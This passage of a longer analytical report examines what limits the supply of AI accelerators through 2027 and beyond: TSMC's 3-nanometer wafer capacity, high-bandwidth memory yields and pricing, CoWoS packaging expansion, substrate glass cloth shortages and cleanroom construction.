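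For 2027, Global Semi Research expects 50,000 wafers a month of added capacity on top of 200,000. Half would come from converting part of an existing fab, and half from a new section of TSMC's N3 site. The new section would start production in late June 2027 at the earliest and take up to a year to reach its full 25,000 a month. If output rises evenly from July 2027 to July 2028, the section will make about 37,500 wafers in 2027, compared with 300,000 in a year at its full rate.

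These capacity figures may be too low. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while TSMC's total revenue grew by 30%. If wafer sales kept pace with total revenue, N3 revenue grew by about 70% in two quarters, compared with a 20% rise in reported capacity. Higher prices, fuller production lines and the timing of shipments could account for much of the difference, but revenue data alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

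TSMC has also raised its 2026 capital spending budget, from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. The company spent $101 billion in the previous three years combined. Not all of the increase will add capacity, because some of it will cover rising equipment prices, which Wei gave as the second reason for the increase, after stronger demand.

### How long the shortage could last

In January 2026, TSMC's management said that its own wafer supply, not electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In March, SemiAnalysis also described logic as the tighter stage and said that packaging was easing. By July, however, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was also limiting its customers' growth. If both stages are near their limits, more wafers alone will add few accelerators.

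When an analyst suggested in July that demand for 3-nanometer and newer wafers was 30 to 50% above supply, Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". Accounts of the October call differ slightly on how the gap will change. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their requests. Neither account suggests that the shortage will end in 2027.

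Customers' requests probably overstate what they will buy. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If two chip designers both expect to supply the same data center, for example, TSMC will hear about the same demand twice. The company therefore makes its own forecast and checks on data centers' progress. In October it said demand still exceeded supply after it had taken electricity and customers' finances into account. TSMC has a commercial interest in sounding confident, but it also has to pay for the fabs if the demand doesn't appear.

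### Samsung and Intel

Only Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC in the most advanced logic. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that by July the shortage was pushing demand toward other foundries, which make chips to customers' designs. Samsung has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though Tesla is developing both with TSMC as well. SemiAnalysis also says that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data center supply chain.

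Each foundry has its own transistors and design rules, so a designer moving a chip from TSMC to another foundry has to redo much of the physical layout and make test chips. Wei said in July that the whole process takes about five years. His figure includes the time to prepare capacity and ramp it up, and he has an obvious interest in making the switch sound difficult. A foundry with a finished fab and spare capacity could be quicker, but a designer that decided to switch in late 2026 would still be unlikely to get many chips before 2028.

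Intel's capacity is also much smaller. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) estimates that the main production line for 18A, Intel's most advanced process, can make at most about 40,000 wafers a month. It estimates about 90,000 for TSMC's N2 at the end of 2026 but warns that this figure is uncertain, with other estimates as high as 140,000. If a quarter of Intel's line made AI chips for other companies, that would be 10,000 wafers a month, about 6% of N3's reported 180,000.

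Intel could also help by using fewer of TSMC's wafers. It buys N3 wafers for two families of PC processors, Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake. If Intel replaced these processors with ones made in its own fabs, TSMC could sell those N3 wafers to accelerator designers, who would not have to redesign their chips.

Another possible source is Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX. In October, TSMC said it was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. The talks were unfinished, and Wei said TSMC would have to operate the plant. This arrangement would give TSMC more space without giving chip designers a second supplier.

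## High-bandwidth memory

GPUs made from extra N3 wafers also need HBM, which has been in short supply for years. Expanding memory output doesn't increase the number of accelerators proportionally, because a bit of HBM takes several times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and each generation of accelerators has carried more HBM.

### How memory makers build a stack

The manufacturer prints memory cells on a wafer much as it would for laptop memory. It also etches thousands of vertical holes in each die and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias, or TSVs, carry signals up and down the finished stack. The manufacturer then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, cuts it into dies, and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor.

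HBM is fast because it has so many connections. A stack of HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, has 2,048 data lines, each making about ten billion transfers a second. That comes to around 2.5 terabytes a second, by Patel's figures. Ordinary memory attached along the same stretch of the chip's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, and the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

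The cost is wafer area. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM has needed about three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expect nearly four times for HBM4 and more again for its successor, HBM4E. Two things determine the ratio:

wafer ratio = (HBM area per bit ÷ ordinary area per bit) × (ordinary yield ÷ HBM yield)

The area is larger because the vias and the wide interface occupy silicon that could have held memory cells. HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3E, the previous generation, which probably explains part of the rise toward four. The yield is lower because a stack can fail even when every die in it was good. Yields for twelve-layer HBM3E stacks are as low as 75%, according to *What Comes After HBM*, a personal blog (Morehead, 2026).

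For example, suppose HBM takes twice the area per bit, 90% of ordinary dies work, 80% of HBM dies work, and 75% of stacks survive assembly. The ratio is 2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.75), or 3. If makers raised the stack yield to 85%, the ratio would fall to about 2.65, and the same wafers would give 13% more HBM.

Taller stacks fail more often. If each layer has the same independent chance of spoiling the stack, a 75% yield over twelve layers means each layer succeeds 97.6% of the time. Eight layers would then yield about 83%. Speed requirements cause further losses. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second on each line, a speed memory makers struggled to reach at acceptable yields. Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung. By October, SK Hynix said its HBM4 yield was above plan but didn't give the figure.

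### More memory in every chip

Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and the B300 has 288. Suppose memory makers supplied enough HBM for one million H200s and then doubled their output. If all of the doubled output went into B300s, it would be enough for 979,000, so the pass-through, measured by the number of accelerators, would be slightly below zero.

A B300 does more than twice as much computing as an H200, so the gain in H100-equivalents would still have been large. But 100% more HBM would have meant far less than 100% more GPUs.

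Other accelerators also carry more memory than their predecessors. AMD's MI400 has 50% more than the MI350. Amazon's Trainium3 and one of Google's eighth-generation TPUs use twelve-layer stacks where their predecessors used eight. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, to have about four times as much memory as Rubin. If HBM per accelerator rises 50%, HBM production has to rise 50% to supply the same number of accelerators, and an 80% rise in production supplies only 20% more.

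In late 2026, designers began to consider using less memory per GPU. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of twelve dies, or 96 dies at 3 gigabytes each. With eight-layer stacks it would need 64 dies and have 192 gigabytes, so the DRAM dies for two GPUs would be enough for three. The GPU would lose capacity but not bandwidth, since the number of data lines in each stack doesn't depend on the number of layers. Patel says that in many cases GPUs don't use all their memory capacity.

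SK Hynix confirmed on its October earnings call that some customers were moving this way to build more accelerators from a limited supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). TrendForce, a market research firm, expects eight-layer HBM4 to outsell twelve-layer in the second half of 2027.

The extra half would also need 50% more base dies, computing dies and packaging. The saving in DRAM may shrink with HBM4E. If HBM4E dies hold 4 gigabytes, an eight-layer stack will hold 32 gigabytes, not much less than the 36 in a twelve-layer HBM4 stack. But a larger-capacity die usually takes up more of the wafer.

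This change suggests that memory is limiting production, since a designer with plenty of memory would have less reason to make it. But cost is also a motive. 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, reports TrendForce's estimate that eight-layer stacks will cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte, because the cost of each base die is spread over less memory. Even at that higher price, a GPU with two thirds of the memory would have a memory bill 20 to 27% lower.

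### Turning phone memory into HBM

SemiAnalysis calculated that a 25% cut in 2026 shipments of consumer devices such as phones and PCs would release 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand.

This looks like enough to almost double the HBM supply, but those are bits of ordinary DRAM. The wafers behind them would make only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM:

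| Cut in consumer devices | Ordinary DRAM released, relative to 2026 HBM demand | As HBM, at 3 times the wafer | As HBM, at 4 times the wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 160% | 53% | 40% |

In the 25% case, the released wafers could make HBM for 3 to 4 million Rubin GPUs. Without the conversion, the figure would have been 12 million.

Those GPUs also need ordinary DRAM. Each pair shares a Vera CPU with up to 1.5 terabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. One GPU's 288 gigabytes of HBM use as much wafer area as 864 to 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and its half of the CPU's memory adds as much as 768 gigabytes more. If the released wafers had to supply both kinds of memory, they would be enough for about 2 million GPUs.

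Logic might run out before memory does. SemiAnalysis also estimates that moving 25% of phone makers' N3 wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. The two scenarios don't match exactly, since the memory one includes PCs, but they suggest that a slump in consumer devices would free more memory than the freed logic could use.

The amount of memory released is also likely to be smaller than the table shows. SemiAnalysis's figures rise in exact proportion to the number of devices cut, as though each lost device had an average amount of memory. But Patel expects phone makers to cut cheap models most, and those have less memory. Suppose half of all phones have 4 gigabytes and half have 12. Cutting 80% of the cheap ones and 20% of the expensive ones would halve the number of phones but release only 35% of the memory.

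Estimates of the cuts vary. In March, SemiAnalysis's main forecast was a 10 to 15% fall in consumer shipments in 2026, and it thought memory makers had already planned for that. In the interview the same month, Patel suggested a much steeper fall for phones, from about 1.1 billion a year to perhaps 800 million. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts 7.8% fewer phones and 10.6% fewer laptops, cuts closest to those in the first row of the table. It also expects 21% more servers, whose makers will compete for the same DRAM.

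Conversion takes time because a fab can't turn half-finished phone memory into HBM. It has to start new wafers with a different design, then put them through TSV and stacking equipment that ordinary DRAM doesn't need. TrendForce's estimates of that equipment come from Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*:

| Wafers per month | Before expansion | End of 2027 | Increase |
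|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, TSV | 180,000 | 280,000 | 56% |
| SK Hynix, TSV | 200,000 | 260,000 | 30% |
| CoWoS-type packaging | 150,000 | 275,000 | 83% |

Samsung and SK Hynix together would have 42% more TSV capacity, about half the growth rate of packaging capacity. Sean concludes that memory will be a tighter constraint than packaging in 2027. That is plausible, but the comparison leaves out Micron's capacity and any spare capacity in either stage at the start.

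### How memory became the bottleneck

At the start of 2025, packaging was still the tightest input. TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity through the year, and Epoch AI finds that HBM then replaced packaging as the tightest input. The share of world HBM going to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon jumped in the first quarter and kept rising. By the second half of the year, the four companies were using nearly all of it.

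Part of the first-quarter jump in the four American designers' share came from the loss of Chinese buyers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to customers in China in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed that market. The closure left more memory for the American designers to buy, so the jump isn't in itself evidence of a shortage. But they soon used up the extra supply as they increased production of the B300 and Google's seventh-generation TPU, which both carry a lot of memory.

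Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs grew from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to the increase in memory per chip.

HBM makes up about 9% of the bits in SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 DRAM demand. Because each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, HBM would use 22 to 28% of DRAM wafers if all of that demand were met. Growth in HBM therefore leaves noticeably less memory for other buyers, which has helped push up the price of ordinary DRAM.

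### When ordinary DRAM pays better

Higher DRAM prices then made HBM less attractive to produce. Makers agree most HBM prices with customers well in advance, while ordinary DRAM prices adjust more quickly. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on contracted HBM. Until then, HBM's higher margins had given makers a clear reason to switch production lines to HBM.

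If HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it must sell for three to four times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. TrendForce puts the average HBM price for 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit. In the March interview, Patel used a round number of $12 per gigabyte for phone memory, or $1.50 per gigabit. At those prices, a wafer of HBM would bring in roughly 28 to 37% as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. HBM also costs more to assemble.

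Patel's number was only an illustration, and large customers often pay less than the market price. But SK Hynix's remarks support the same conclusion. The company said in October that it had agreed on HBM prices and volumes for 2027, and that the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow considerably.

TrendForce's price estimates for 2027 show by how much HBM is catching up:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
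|---|---|---|
| Average HBM price per gigabit | $1.67 | $3.70 |
| HBM4 price per gigabit | at least $2.05 | $3.00 to $5.50 |
| HBM4 for one Rubin GPU (288 GB) | at least $4,700 | $6,900 to $12,700 |

TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise much more slowly. Its quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a rise of 8 to 31% over 2027. If ordinary DRAM still sold at Patel's $1.50, the new HBM price would bring an HBM wafer's revenue to 62 to 82% of an ordinary DRAM wafer's. Ordinary DRAM prices have risen since March, so the true figure is probably lower. The incentive to make HBM will improve in 2027, but it may still be weaker than the incentive to make server memory.

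Memory makers have other reasons to keep making HBM, including signed contracts and the value of remaining an Nvidia supplier for the next generation. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mostly because of multi-year memory purchases. Epoch AI notes reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

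Memory now takes up a large share of data center budgets. Patel put it at about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) gives much higher figures for cloud companies, 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027, which include the flash memory used for storage. The 68% figure is hard to believe. TrendForce expected total spending to grow 50% in 2027, so if memory took 68% of it, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%, even though TrendForce also forecasts 54% more AI chips that year.

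### Supply to 2030

SK Hynix has said each year that the shortage will last longer. In October 2025, it had sold out of HBM through 2026 and expected supply to stay tight in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A year later, the company said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that the shortage would last until 2030.

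SK Hynix's claim to be "effectively" sold out counts orders still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers account for more than 50% of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually run for five years and include deposits, which makes them firmer than ordinary forecasts. But customers' total requests, which SK Hynix puts at more than twice its supply, may include the same kind of double counting that TSMC's chief executive described for logic chips.

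Patel expected new memory fabs to add meaningful space only in late 2027 or 2028. He said memory makers had built none for three or four years, then took several months to react when prices rose, and construction takes about two years. Until the new fabs open, makers are mostly expanding within existing buildings, though Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips.

SK Hynix began operating its new M15X fab ahead of schedule in 2025 and plans to bring it to full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly for HBM4. Its next large addition is the first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, which is one reason it will raise capital spending in 2027. It still expects limited supply to hold DRAM market growth to about 25% in 2027, similar to 2026.

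The company also warned investors that more fabs don't necessarily mean more supply, because HBM takes a growing share of production. New wafers that could raise a maker's ordinary DRAM output by 10% would raise its total bits by only 2.5% if it used them all for HBM4.

### The fear of a glut

Memory makers were slow to build new fabs because the last boom ended badly. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, memory inventory stood at 31 weeks in early 2023. Morehead writes that Samsung cut production by half, while SK Hynix and Micron sold memory for less than it cost to make. A company losing money on every chip had little reason to start a fab that would open two years later.

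Conditions are now the reverse. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion for the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80%. Profits like these encourage all three makers to expand at once, and each must decide without knowing how much the others will add. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors were already worried about oversupply. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, says the danger will come when the new factories start production. SK hynix is more optimistic about prices and forecasts a shortage until 2030, but it benefits when customers believe that forecast and sign long contracts.

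HBM could make a glut worse, because a wafer yields more bits of ordinary DRAM than of HBM. If AI companies cut their orders and makers moved a third of HBM production back to ordinary DRAM, they would lose HBM equal to about 3% of the world's memory bits and gain ordinary DRAM equal to 9 to 12%. The supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 10 to 13% without any new fabs. That would relieve phone and PC makers in 2026, but it could bring prices down sharply in 2028, when several new fabs will be opening.

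Long-term agreements partly protect the makers by setting a price range and requiring deposits, so customers can't easily back out when prices fall. SK Hynix is also limiting its risk by constructing fab buildings early but installing machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This lets it respond faster if the shortage continues. The announced size of a new memory fab is therefore the most it could add, and actual output may stay well below that if orders weaken.

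## Advanced packaging

TSMC's capacity for joining logic dies and HBM stacks grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Packaging was the scarcest input for part of that time, so the expansion is a test of what happens when a company relieves a bottleneck.

### How CoWoS works

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, packed too closely for an ordinary circuit board. Silicon can carry them because chip factories already print much finer lines on it.

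In the original version, CoWoS-S, TSMC prints wiring on a silicon wafer, etches vertical holes and fills them with metal. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on this interposer wafer so that thousands of tiny solder bumps meet the wiring. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, molds a protective layer around the chips, and grinds the back of the wafer to expose the metal in the holes. It then adds larger bumps, cuts the wafer into packages, and mounts each one on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's board.

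Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L. It places small pieces of silicon only where chips need dense wiring and surrounds them with a molded layer, which makes larger packages practical. Epoch AI estimates the price at about $17,000 a wafer, compared with $12,000 for CoWoS-S. With sixteen Blackwell GPUs on a wafer, packaging costs a little over $1,000 per GPU.

### What a failed package destroys

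In 2025, the four largest designers spent $8.3 billion on packaging and $38.5 billion on the logic and memory that went into the packages. On those figures, a failed package wastes about $4.60 of good chips for every dollar of packaging work.

A package with more parts is more likely to fail. If each of the ten joins in a Blackwell GPU (two logic dies and eight HBM stacks) succeeds 99.5% of the time, only 95.1% of packages work. To get 98%, TSMC needs each join to succeed 99.8% of the time. Similarly, if 1% of HBM stacks have a fault that testing missed, nearly 8% of packages will contain at least one bad stack.

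Suppose Nvidia needs a million good GPUs of this kind:

| Needed for one million good GPUs | At 95% packaging yield | At 98% | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2.105 million | 2.041 million | 0.064 million |
| HBM stacks | 8.421 million | 8.163 million | 0.258 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 65,800 | 63,800 | 2,000 |

The saved chips and wafers would make about 32,000 more GPUs, whichever of the three inputs is scarcest.

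Most of the gain from better packaging yields has already happened. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S. CoWoS-L yields started lower, but a change to one of its printing masks fixed the main problem by late 2024. In May 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported yields above 98%. Raising yields from 98% to 100% would add only about 2% to output.

### The expansion of 2023 to 2025

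TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses year-end estimates from the trade press:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in the year, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |

Epoch AI also estimates how many accelerators each designer shipped. Adding up its quarterly figures gives this comparison:

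| Growth | 2023 to 2024 | First nine months of 2024 to the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | 2.6 times | about 2.3 times |
| Accelerators shipped | 2.6 times | 1.25 times |
| H100-equivalents shipped | 3.1 times | 2.9 times |

The shipment figures include Nvidia and Google in both columns and AMD only in the second. They exclude Amazon because Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The 2025 capacity figure allows for eight weeks between packaging and shipment.

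From 2023 to 2024, accelerator shipments and packaging capacity grew at the same rate, as the minimum rule predicts when packaging is the binding stage. The match is partly coincidence, because the table compares capacity at the end of each year with shipments over the whole year. Between the fourth quarters of those years, shipments grew by a factor of only 2.1. The percentage gain in shipments divided by the percentage gain in capacity, a rough measure of pass-through, was therefore between 0.7 and 1.

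In 2025, the same ratio fell to about 0.2. Capacity more than doubled, but the three companies shipped only a quarter more accelerators.

### Why the number of GPUs grew so little

The main reason is that the packages got bigger. Hopper, Nvidia's generation before Blackwell, has one large die and room for six memory stacks. If every die were the maximum 858 square millimeters and every stack took up 121, the chips in a Hopper package would cover about 1,580 square millimeters and those in a Blackwell package about 2,680. A wafer that holds 16 Blackwell packages would then hold about 27 Hopper packages.

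Suppose Nvidia uses 100 CoWoS wafers one year, all for Hopper, and gets 2,700 GPUs. The next year it uses 200 wafers, all for Blackwell, and gets 3,200 GPUs, only 19% more. But Epoch AI counts each Blackwell GPU as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so total computing performance triples. Both increases are close to the actual figures for 2025, although Nvidia was still shipping some Hopper GPUs and the actual totals include other companies' chips.

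Google's figures also show why chip counts can mislead. In late 2024, Google replaced its TPU v5e with the v6e, which has nearly five times the computing performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, TPU shipments through Google's partner Broadcom grew about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the total computing performance of those shipments doubled.

Unsold chips account for another part of the gap. Nvidia couldn't sell 1.3 to 1.4 million H20 and H200 GPUs because of export rules. At 27 GPUs a wafer, these would have used about 50,000 CoWoS wafers. Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024.

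Packages are still getting larger. TSMC measures them in multiples of the largest area its lithography machines can print. In October 2026, its chief executive said that packages of five times that area were in volume production with very good yields, and that the company was developing versions of nine and fourteen times, according to 张. Large squares fit badly on a round wafer:

| Package size, in maximum print areas | Square packages that fit on a wafer |
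|---|---|
| 5 | 12 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 14 | 3 |

The largest package has 2.8 times the area of the smallest, but uses four times as much of the wafer supply. TSMC is working on a version of CoWoS called CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and should waste less at the edges. Until CoPoS is in use, a forecast that converts CoWoS wafers into accelerators at today's rate will probably be too high.

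### When packaging stopped being the limit

Memory was the other reason that more packaging produced few extra GPUs in 2025. Epoch AI estimates what share of CoWoS capacity Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in each quarter. Applying those shares to the year-end estimates, with steady growth in between, gives the number of wafers:

| 2025 | CoWoS capacity, wafers | Share used by the four designers | Wafers used |
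|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 125,000 | 99% | 123,000 |
| Second quarter | 149,000 | 83% | 124,000 |
| Third quarter | 173,000 | 86% | 149,000 |
| Fourth quarter | 198,000 | 84% | 166,000 |

Packaging capacity rose by about a fifth between the first and second quarters, but the four designers' use of it barely increased. From the first quarter to the fourth, capacity grew 59% while their use grew 35%. By then, HBM had become the scarcer input.

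The remaining sixth of TSMC's packaging capacity was not necessarily all idle, because that figure also includes other designers' chips and errors in the estimates. Epoch AI warns that its first-quarter figure is fragile, since many of its simulations put demand above supply. Some of the spare capacity was also the wrong kind for Blackwell, which needs CoWoS-L. Industry reports from mid-2025 described inventory building up in CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

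An Epoch AI data analysis gives a higher figure, with the same four companies using over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the choice of months. The data analysis covers the period when TSMC was packaging the chips that shipped in 2025, roughly November 2024 to November 2025. That period includes the end of 2024, when capacity was very tight, and leaves out the last weeks of 2025, when capacity was highest. Capacity in that period was 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, compared with about 645,000 for the calendar year. The quarterly figures above add up to about 562,000 wafers used, which is 87% of the calendar-year total and about 93% of the smaller one. The two analyses also treat unsold inventory differently, so they would differ slightly even over the same months. The 80 to 85% that Epoch AI gives elsewhere describes only the period after TSMC's expansion had eased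 the shortage.

The effect of the packaging expansion is hard to isolate because other stages were growing too. HBM sales almost doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. If memory makers had not increased output, most of the new packaging capacity would have gone unused. The 2024 figures support a pass-through close to 1 while packaging was scarce and the chips stayed the same. The 2025 figures show that this can end quickly, since the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity in one quarter, but in the next a sixth of it was used by others or left unused.

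### The shortage returns in 2026

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that the packaging constraint was easing. They said TSMC was planning packaging capacity around the supply of N3 wafers and so had little reason to build more.

Later reports describe a worse shortage. On TSMC's July earnings call, an analyst asked about competition from Intel's packaging, and Wei answered that CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight". Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging companies were expanding as well. Two weeks later, Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that packaging companies were raising prices. In September, Chen (2026) cited supply-chain sources in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* and reported that CoWoS was still short. Tom's Hardware published *TSMC reportedly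 weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* in late October.

Much of this evidence comes from one trade newspaper, DIGITIMES, and its sources may well be repeating one another. Wei also had a reason to stress demand when answering a question about a competitor. The price increases are better evidence, because a packaging company with idle machines would struggle to raise prices. The later reports are probably right about the second half of 2026, and SemiAnalysis may still have been right in March.

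One possible explanation is that N3 output rose faster than expected. If TSMC had planned its packaging for fewer wafers, the extra dies would have filled the packaging lines. Demand from other chips is also growing. Morgan Stanley expects processors for AI agents to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

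A 20% rise in packaging prices wouldn't reduce demand much, because it would add about $210 to the cost of a Blackwell GPU, which Epoch AI estimates sells for $37,000 or more.

TSMC seems to have expanded faster than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's sources put capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. By September, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) put it at 130,000, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028, based on a Taiwanese report. Chen (2026) reported market talk of at least 200,000 for 2027 in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. If these figures are right, TSMC will add about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and at least 70,000 in 2027, compared with about 32,000 in 2025.

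Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to the same article. A machine that TSMC orders in December 2026 would arrive between July and September 2027 at the earliest. Even if TSMC used it immediately, the first extra accelerators would ship about eight weeks later. Adding a machine is still much faster than building a new logic or memory fab, as long as TSMC already has a building to put it in.

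### Other packaging companies

A chip designer that can't get enough CoWoS capacity can sometimes have another company do the packaging. Chiam and colleagues name ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor as companies that have taken on CoWoS work before. When Nvidia expected permission to sell H200s in China, it went to Amkor to package them. The H200 suited outsourcing because it is an older design with a smaller package than Blackwell.

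Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges of neighboring chips. It has no large interposer, so the package doesn't use up interposer wafers. Amazon and Google are adopting it to different degrees for Trainium and the TPU, according to Chiam and colleagues.

Outside packaging raises total output only if the designer can also get the other parts. Suppose TSMC can package 100 accelerators, Intel can package 15, and there is enough memory for 108. The designer gets 108 accelerators, and packaging capacity for seven more goes unused at Intel or TSMC. That is still 8% more than TSMC could package alone, a considerable gain for a designer that would otherwise wait most of a year for new machines at TSMC.

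Before an existing chip can move to EMIB, the positions of its connections have to match Intel's bridges, and the designer has to test the new package for heat and warping. EMIB is therefore more useful for a chip still in development than as a quick remedy for a GPU already in production.

### Substrates and glass cloth

Every package also needs a substrate, whether TSMC, Amkor or Intel assembles it. A large substrate has a core of glass cloth and resin, with layers of copper wiring on both sides. The best cloth, called T-glass, expands very little when heated, as does silicon. If the substrate expanded much more than the silicon, the package would bend and its solder joints could crack.

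T-glass is now scarce. The Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus expects supply to fall 5 to 15% short of demand and the gap to widen in 2027, according to Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026). Larger packages worsen the shortage because they need larger substrates. EMIB doesn't ease it, because it puts more of the wiring in the substrate.

Chip companies have started paying for new substrate factories. Second Order by TKN cites a Korean newspaper report that Nvidia and Tesla will invest about $2.8 billion in new lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics. It also cites industry talk in Taiwan that Intel, Nvidia and AMD have paid substrate makers deposits of more than NT$100 billion, roughly $3 billion. But a new substrate line can't produce anything without cloth, and Kinsus considers materials a greater risk than machines.

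A 10% shortage of T-glass cloth may reduce accelerator output by less than 10%. Suppose AI substrates account for half of demand and their makers outbid everyone else. They would get all the cloth they need, and other buyers would get 80% of what they wanted. The shortage is already spreading to substrates for memory chips, which suggests that this is happening to some extent. AI companies can afford to outbid other buyers because the cloth is a tiny part of the price of a GPU. As AI's share of demand grows, however, there will be less cloth to take from other buyers, and Second Order by TKN expects substrates to remain a constraint until 2028.

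## Cleanroom construction and the time it saves

TSMC can add packaging machines within about a year if it has a building ready for them. In 2026 it was short of buildings for making logic wafers, and memory makers were short of buildings too. In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC had to build more cleanroom space before it could install more machines, and that it would not fully meet demand for the next two years. When an analyst raised the lack of cleanroom space on TSMC's April call, Wei replied that the company had to speed up both cleanroom construction and machine purchases.

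The shortage goes back to several years in which memory makers and TSMC invested too little in new fabs. When AI orders filled the existing cleanrooms, few new ones were close to opening.

### What a cleanroom needs

The wires on an advanced chip are much narrower than a speck of dust, so one speck can ruin a die. Many chipmakers work to the ISO class 5 standard, which allows at most 3,520 particles of half a micrometer or larger in a cubic meter of air. Ordinary indoor air can contain tens of millions. To keep the cleanroom's air clean, fans in the ceiling push it through filters and down through holes in the floor, day and night.

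A chipmaker can't just rent a warehouse and install its machines there. The temperature and humidity in a cleanroom have to stay nearly constant. The floor can hardly vibrate, because lithography machines line up each layer of a chip with the one below to within a few nanometers. The level under the cleanroom holds pumps, power supplies, and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water.

An old fab is a better starting point. TSMC plans to close two fabs that use smaller, older wafer sizes. Wei said in April that the company would use the space to support its most advanced chips, but he didn't say how. Old buildings often lack the height and floor strength that EUV tools need, so TSMC may use these sites for other steps, such as packaging or testing.

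### From an empty site to full output

To start a fab project, a company needs land, permits, and connections for large amounts of water and electricity. Builders put up the shell (the foundations, frame, walls and roof) and then fit out the cleanroom inside it.

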